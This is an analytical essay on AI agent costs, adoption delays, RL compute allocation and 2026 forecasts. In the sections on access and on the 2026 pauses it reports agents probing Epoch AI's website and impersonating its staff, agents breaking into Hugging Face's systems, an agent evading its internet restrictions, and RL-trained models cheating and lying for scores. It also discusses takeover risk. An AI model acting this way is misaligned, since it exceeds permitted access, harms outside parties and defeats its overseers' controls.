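Ryan Greenblatt thinks Ord's argument combines two reasons for rising costs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a larger task also costs more when a person does it. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $6, or 5% of an engineer's wage for the same work. If a new agent does a ten-hour task for $60, the cost has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the wage, so the agent keeps its cost advantage over human labour. If the ten-hour task costs $600 instead, the cost has risen to 50% of the wage, and another increase like that would make the agent more expensive than the engineer.

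Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 did not require much more compute relative to human cost. He makes an exception for AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably did. His charts use invented data to illustrate the two kinds of progress, so they don't show which was more common. A commenter suggested checking whether the cost of METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does, which would settle much of the argument.

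In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepted that longer reasoning makes new models expensive to use, but estimated that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability then falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold over eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

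Developers cut the cost by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and running them on better chips. Epoch AI warns that the trend could slow, because very small models may never be capable agents. Small models do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle on other tasks, so the price of reaching a benchmark score may exaggerate the savings.

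Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord describes the newest model on the hardest tasks it can do, while Epoch AI describes how the price of the same performance falls later. A company that waits pays less, but the wait is part of the delay between capability and wide use.

How long the wait lasts depends on what happens to the cost of a completed task:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

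If the price per token halves but an agent uses four times as many tokens, each attempt costs twice as much. Studies of AI prices measure different parts of this calculation.

| Study | What the price covers | Annual change |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models over time | List price per token | 7% fall |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | List price per token, across models on sale | 40% fall |
| Epoch AI, token prices | Cheapest price per token for a given test score | 9- to 900-fold fall |
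| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Epoch AI, completed tasks | Cheapest way to reach a given level of performance | 13-fold fall |

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores for hundreds of models. Existing models hardly got cheaper between January 2025 and July 2026. Almost all of the fall in quality-adjusted prices came from new models that were more capable than older ones at a similar price. The 40% estimate for this fall is uncertain, with an interval from 10% to 59%, and quality-adjusted prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

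The other studies mostly follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so a single efficient new model can lower the price sharply. In Epoch AI's earlier study of token prices, the price of matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year. That study didn't account for newer models using more tokens per answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's latest estimate, published in September 2026, also accounts for different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

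Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against a fall, because Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models in the Epoch AI study that found the 13-fold fall. The current version of Zhu's paper withdraws a result for completed tasks that an earlier version had reported.

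The choice between these estimates greatly affects the forecast for long tasks. If the first capable agent costs k times as much as a person, and its cost falls r-fold a year, the agent will cost the same as the person after log(k)/log(r) years. The last column below assumes that the cost of a completed task falls only as fast as Zhu's quality-adjusted price per token.

| First agent's cost compared with a person's | 13-fold fall a year | 5-fold fall a year | 40% fall a year |
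|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 5 months | 16 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 17 months | 4.5 years |
| 100 times | 22 months | almost 3 years | 9 years |

At either of the faster rates, running costs would add only a year or two to the delay unless the first agents are extremely expensive. But none of the studies priced month-long projects, which may need large models for longer than benchmark tasks do.

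A shortage of chips could also keep prices high. Epoch AI expects that a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that process long histories. Customers who need the best models would pay more, and everyone else would move to smaller ones. But supply is growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models.

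So far, running costs have slowed adoption in some companies without stopping it. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, while 60% expected their organisation to invest more over the next year. The companies that profited most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say cost limited their use of coding agents, presumably because they use these agents heavily.

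### The cost of checking

Even if agents cost almost nothing to run, someone still has to find out whether the work is any good. Suppose a reviewer catches every failure, and the company then starts again with a new attempt. The average cost of an accepted result is

(running cost + checking cost) / success rate

A month of an engineer's work on the invoicing software costs about $20,000 at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. The table assumes each attempt by an agent costs $1,000 to run.

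| Cost of checking one attempt | 20% success | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (about a day) | $10,000 | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| $5,000 (about a week) | $30,000 | $12,000 | $7,500 |
| $10,000 (about two weeks) | $55,000 | $22,000 | $13,750 |

An agent that usually fails is still much cheaper than the engineer if each attempt takes a day to check, but if checking takes two weeks, even an agent that succeeds half the time costs more than the engineer. Cheaper compute would make little difference when checking is slow. If checking takes a week and the agent succeeds half the time, making the agent free to run would only lower the cost from $12,000 to $10,000.

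These figures are optimistic in two ways. First, an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so retrying may not help. METR found that models fail some tasks on every attempt. Second, reviewers miss some failures. If half of all attempts fail and the reviewer misses one failure in ten, about 9% of the accepted results are faulty. At an 80% success rate, about 2% are. In invoicing software, one faulty result could cause months of wrong bills.

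Companies will therefore probably first delegate long tasks that automatic tests can mostly check. To check part of the invoicing project, a company could run last year's invoices through the new program and compare the totals with the old ones.

Checking also takes experienced people. Observer argues that AI is taking over the entry-level work through which employees used to learn their jobs. If so, companies could have fewer people who know enough to supervise a growing number of agents.

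### Access and responsibility

To replace the invoicing software, an agent needs to read customer records, change a live database and perhaps write to suppliers. The longer it works alone, the more damage it can do before anyone notices. A company can make the agent ask permission for each risky step, but then someone has to be available to answer, and much of the saving disappears.

Events in 2026 have given companies reason to be cautious. Epoch AI reported that in three incidents in October, agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents did not reach any private data, but they had acted against an organisation that had nothing to do with their task. A company whose agent did the same to a supplier could face a legal claim.

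If an agent causes damage, the company using it, the AI developer and the maker of the agent software might all deny responsibility. Until contracts, insurance and court decisions make it clearer who is responsible, a cautious company will limit its agents to copies of its data and to actions it can undo. Website owners may also block agents, as Amazon already does with most of them. These restrictions matter less for writing code on an isolated computer than for work that involves customers or money, so software development should again be among the first uses.

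### Reorganising the work

Companies often have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they also rearranged their machines and production. With AI, a company that used to spend a month writing software may get the code in two days but still need three weeks to agree on what the software should do.

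McKinsey's survey offers some support for this. Among the 6% of respondents whose organisations benefited most from AI, nearly three-quarters said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. Redesign may have caused the higher profits, but well-run companies might also be better at both redesigning workflows and making profits. The 6% were only 92 people.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages, which are advances in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, and a better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Where mistakes are dangerous, companies also have to learn from experience in small steps, because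 they can't let a system fail thousands of times on real customers or patients. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity.

Alexander accepts that diffusion is hard but expects it to go faster. In Astral Codex Ten, he defines the delay as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that figure because AI has spread faster so far, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage.

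He admits that ten years is a naive estimate. Adding it to his median of 2034 for the capability would put AI in half of knowledge-work jobs around 2044, though the sum of two medians isn't strictly the median of the total. His definition is also demanding. Many companies could be using agents for month-long software projects well before AI does half of all knowledge work, and even before it can do 90% of it.

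The main argument for a shorter delay is that capable AI can help with its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s had to hire technicians, buy specialised software and train its staff. An AI system able to do most office jobs could do much of this work itself, starting on the day the company signs the contract. In an early sign of something similar, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

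Regulation is Alexander's main reason for expecting a longer delay, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he puts on a delay of more than ten years. But he notes that regulators held up even Waymo's self-driving cars for only about five years. Many office jobs need no government approval, and AI's success in those could persuade regulators to allow it in others.

He also gives an even chance that AI will surpass the best human experts in most fields within four years of being able to do 90% of knowledge work. In most of his scenarios, then, much more capable systems arrive while companies are still adopting the earlier ones. That would make forecasts based on the personal computer less useful, because computers never became able to manage their own installation.

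Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where the delay isn't caused by a shortage of skilled labour. An agent could connect a company's new invoicing software to its bank and write the training manual in an afternoon. But a careful finance director might still want to run the old and new systems side by side until the annual accounts are finished, which means waiting for the financial year to end however capable the agent is.

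## What do short or long timelines imply for the pace of RL scaling?

A developer that expects AI to take over AI research within a year or two should concentrate its RL on programming and research tasks. If it expects a longer wait, it has more time to earn back the cost of training in hundreds of office skills. Either way, RL compute shouldn't outgrow the rest of the budget for long. A developer that expects very capable systems soon may also want to slow down. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their RL for safety reasons.

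### Is heavy spending on RL a sign of long timelines?

Most forecasters reason from RL to a date, but Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reasoned from timelines to the value of scaling RL. AI companies were paying for environments that teach a model individual skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel noted that people don't have to practise every program they might use before they start a job. He argued that if AI systems that learn on the job like people are close, most of this training will soon be pointless, and that if they aren't, AI that can do nearly all knowledge work isn't close either. He was therefore puzzled that some people had short timelines and were also enthusiastic about scaling up RL.

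One of his examples is robotics. A person with very little practice can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough. Developers still have to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry from a thousand different homes, because their models learn so slowly.

Patel also describes a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. But each lab prepares its slides differently, and a job contains many small tasks like this one. He thinks building a separate training process for each of them would cost more than it saved.

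He also didn't accept slow adoption as the reason companies weren't using AI more. He argued that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly, and that an AI worker with the same abilities could read all of a company's files in minutes. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he took the AI companies' much lower revenue as a sign that their models lacked important abilities. He put the gap at four orders of magnitude, but with revenue of around $20 billion it was closer to three. At the time, he thought human-level learning on the job could take another 5 to 10 years.

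Spending on office environments is weak evidence for long timelines, because companies might buy them whatever timelines they expected. Suppose a company that expects long timelines has a 95% chance of buying office environments, and one that expects short timelines has an 80% chance because it wants revenue in the meantime. Someone who thought a company was 50% likely to expect long timelines should raise that only to 54% after seeing the purchase.

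### Would an AI researcher be enough?

RL doesn't have to teach a model every job if it can produce an AI researcher that finds a better way for models to learn. In 2025 Patel found this very implausible, because people had worked on the problem for most of a century and the automated researcher would lack learning abilities that children have. He added that AI companies didn't seem to be counting on this plan, since they were paying to train models in skills an AI researcher doesn't need, such as making PowerPoint slides.

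Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* defends the plan. With today's methods, automating the whole economy might require millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. But AI systems inside a data centre could first develop an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, and developers could then gather the data for other jobs in a few months.

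The weak point is the first step, because the AI would develop its algorithm on virtual tasks and the algorithm might not work as well on real ones. Some precedents are encouraging. Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also worked for generating images.

AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more doubtful in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

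### Could broad RL produce a general learner?

AI companies are betting that enough varied practice will teach models general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity, according to Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Mechanize has the same hope. During training, a model may need a million times as many examples as a person. But the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so how well the model learns within a session matters more. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a model that could hold six months of work in its context might not need any further training.

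Holding that much context takes a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for each token it reads. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, or half the memory of one of Nvidia's older eight-chip servers. Newer designs can reduce this considerably.

Patel's main doubt is about work that can't be replayed. A thousand agents can practise the same programming task on identical copies of the code, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon's website. He thinks this partly explains why AI has been slow to learn to use ordinary websites, even though the results are easy to check. Developers can get around the problem by copying the websites, but they can't copy a court case or a new business, where the outcome may take years and nobody can rerun events to see which decision mattered. In the invoicing project, a developer can copy the old software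 but not the accounts department.

Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Patel asked Amodei in February 2026 why companies were building so many RL environments. Amodei replied that models already generalise a good deal beyond what they are trained on. But he also said that a model can get worse when its context is longer than it was in training. Patel thinks this suggests that practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

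Even if broad RL never produces a general learner, the skills it teaches can earn back their cost. Suppose a set of spreadsheet environments costs $10 million and brings in an extra $1 million a month. It breaks even in ten months, so it is still worth buying for a company that expects a human-like learner in two years. If the learner arrives after six months instead, the company loses $4 million.

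Patel accepts that it makes sense to train models once on tools almost everyone uses, such as browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on company-specific knowledge. That is a good reason to doubt that such training can automate whole jobs, though the training could still be a good investment.

### Why Patel changed his forecast

By November 2026, Patel believed the reply he had found implausible a year earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published three days before his interview with Paul Christiano, he wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

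Progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In autumn 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Ord has pointed out that there is still little evidence that AI can ask profound new mathematical questions. But Patel argues that AI research depends less on that ability, because AI companies mostly want a training method that measurably works better, whereas mathematicians want to understand. A system could find such a method by testing many ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier this way.

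On 24 November, after the Christiano interview, Patel answered objections to the essay and stood by his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks models lack basic learning abilities, and notes that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he expects automated AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would make models better at almost everything.

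Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining measures of progress that a model can't game. Patel suggested several, including prediction error on unseen text and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that in his study with Han, training data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. AI researchers can do that work without being experts in any other field.

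This makes the route through an automated researcher more plausible than it seemed in 2025. But a developer can rerun a video game as often as it likes, so success in games is weak evidence that a system would learn quickly in an accounts department. Patel's original argument is still a reason to doubt that more RL on separate skills will automate most jobs, but it no longer leads him to expect a long wait, because he thinks AI can find a better way to learn.

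### How should a developer divide its compute?

Ord's rule for dividing compute between pretraining, RL and inference is a useful starting point. Suppose a model's capability is

a × log(P) + b × log(R) + c × log(I)

where P, R and I are the compute for pretraining, RL and inference, and a, b and c measure how much each one helps. With a fixed total, moving compute between them stops helping when

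a/P = b/R = c/I

The best shares are therefore proportional to a, b and c. With Ord's suggested ratio of 3 to 1 to 2, RL gets 17% of the compute. If RL were three times as efficient, the ratio would be 3 to 3 to 2 and RL would get 38%.

Tripling RL's efficiency justifies only a 2.25-fold increase in RL compute. A developer that uses less than the best share of its compute for RL should scale RL quickly until it reaches that share. After that, RL compute should grow at the same rate as total compute, whether timelines are short or long.

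Timelines matter more for research on methods, because its benefits take time to accumulate. Suppose a developer moves a quarter of its training compute to experiments, and its methods then improve threefold a year instead of twofold. Its training runs lose 0.125 orders of magnitude of compute, but the faster improvement adds the equivalent of 0.176 orders of magnitude a year. The gain offsets the loss after about eight and a half months. A developer that expects its most important training run before then should keep that compute for training.

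The table shows where the next increase in compute should go under each combination.

| | More RL adds a lot | More RL adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | RL on programming and AI research, plus inference to run the resulting agents | Pretraining, plus inference for agents that look for better methods |
| Long timelines | RL in many occupations, including realistic long projects | Research on methods, then pretraining, with RL only for skills that soon pay for themselves |

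With short timelines, inference is important because automated researchers need chips to run on, and office skills are worth training mainly if they bring in money quickly. With long timelines and efficient RL, a developer can afford to build expensive practice projects like the invoicing software because it has years to sell the skills the model learns.

In December 2025, Patel expected roughly this combination of long timelines and inefficient RL. If both hold, the most valuable research might be on ways for models to learn from their work. One method he discusses is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model that remembers the whole session acts as a teacher, and the base model learns to make similar predictions without that memory. This needs no automatic grader and provides a learning signal at every token, but it only helps if the model drew the right lessons. Patel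 imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent could work with someone for a week, get a thumbs up, and pass on what it learned.

A company can also spend too fast even if it is right about short timelines. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei held in February that overextending can be fatal for a company growing tenfold a year. For example, a company with $10 billion in revenue that expects tenfold growth might commit to $80 billion of compute for next year. If revenue grew only fivefold, to $50 billion, the company would be $30 billion short.

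Companies don't publish how they divide their compute, but what is known suggests they are hedging. Patel says 30–50% goes to inference, a range that includes the one-third in Ord's ratio. OpenAI scaled up RL while barely scaling pretraining, then returned to pretraining in 2026. The tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, which fits a bet on automated research. Companies also keep buying RL environments for office work. Hedging has worked well so far, as *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that pretraining, RL, extra inference and better software for agents have all kept producing gains.

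### The pauses of 2026

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused RL on its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This condition is close to requiring a safety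 case, a documented argument that a training run is safe enough to go ahead.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity tests.

RL is a natural place to intervene because it rewards whatever earns a high score. Christiano and Wiblin warn that models trained this way increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that punishing them sometimes just teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

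On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a broader slowdown. It proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The pauses were too short to change the forecasts much. Stopping all progress for two weeks would delay later milestones by about two weeks, while halving the pace for a year would delay them by six months.

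### Should developers slow down if timelines are short?

In his interview with Patel, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if companies develop AI at full speed. He wants them to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and model weights. If a company builds a dangerous system before it has good security and then stops, someone could steal the system and continue developing it, which would put the company under pressure to resume.

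Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees that theft is a serious risk. He doubts that anyone could stop a government from stealing a model that runs on several cloud companies' chips. But he thinks people worry too much that rivals would catch up during a pause.

Pausing algorithmic progress would slow RL more than the recent pauses did. In the earlier calculation for RL after parity, effective RL compute grows by 2.05 orders of magnitude a year if methods improve rapidly. If methods stopped improving and physical compute kept growing fourfold a year, growth would fall to 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining error could instead speed RL up, as Kaplan warned.

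Critics question whether such a slowdown is necessary now. In Liron Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, cybersecurity expert Zack Korman argues that AI systems will fail in ways that don't cause extinction and that give people a chance to stop them. Shapira replies that he doesn't see anyone at the companies with clear power to press stop.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports Korman, since OpenAI contained its agents and then changed its plans, but the agents had already taken full control of the test they were in. Christiano thinks a similar incident with a much more capable model could be hard to recover from. He and Korman therefore disagree mainly about whether a small failure will come before one people can't reverse.

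Another objection to a pause, raised in the discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil on Patel's podcast, is that if companies pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake. A pause also does less good if timelines are long. If dangerous systems are 15 years away, stopping for six months in 2027 would delay useful products and remove little of the danger. Companies could also make up some of the lost time afterwards with the chips they had bought during the pause.

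Mowshowitz thinks no plan should depend on one date. He argues that a plan is inadequate if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the decisive events come later.

### What has happened since October?

Companies have kept releasing more capable models. Around the start of October, OpenAI withdrew its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures (the model didn't reliably behave as intended), but released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. By late November, Mowshowitz was covering two more OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Gemini Neon. According to The Random Archivist's personal blog, *2027*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to improve AI systems as "High". The blog also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on 28 October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases, and that he expected this to accelerate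 over the next year.

Efforts to coordinate have moved more slowly. The voluntary White House accord of late September allowed companies to meet and agree on safety standards, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188*. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz considers it weaker than a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act. In November, he still described a collective slowdown as possible but unlikely.

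### Why short forecasts assume no slowdown

The 2027 forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and Christiano's estimate both assume that nobody slows down much. Compute and benchmark trends can help predict how fast the technology would advance if companies kept going, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a board will stop a training run or governments will sign a treaty.

These forecasters also want to influence those decisions. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A developer deciding whether to slow down needs to know what would happen if it didn't, so a forecast that assumes no slowdown is more useful to it than one that already includes its response.

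Someone who wants to know what will actually happen has to add the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 55% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is one in three. The overall chance is then

(2/3 × 55%) + (1/3 × 10%) = 40%

A person could therefore agree that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down, and still think 2027 will probably end without one.
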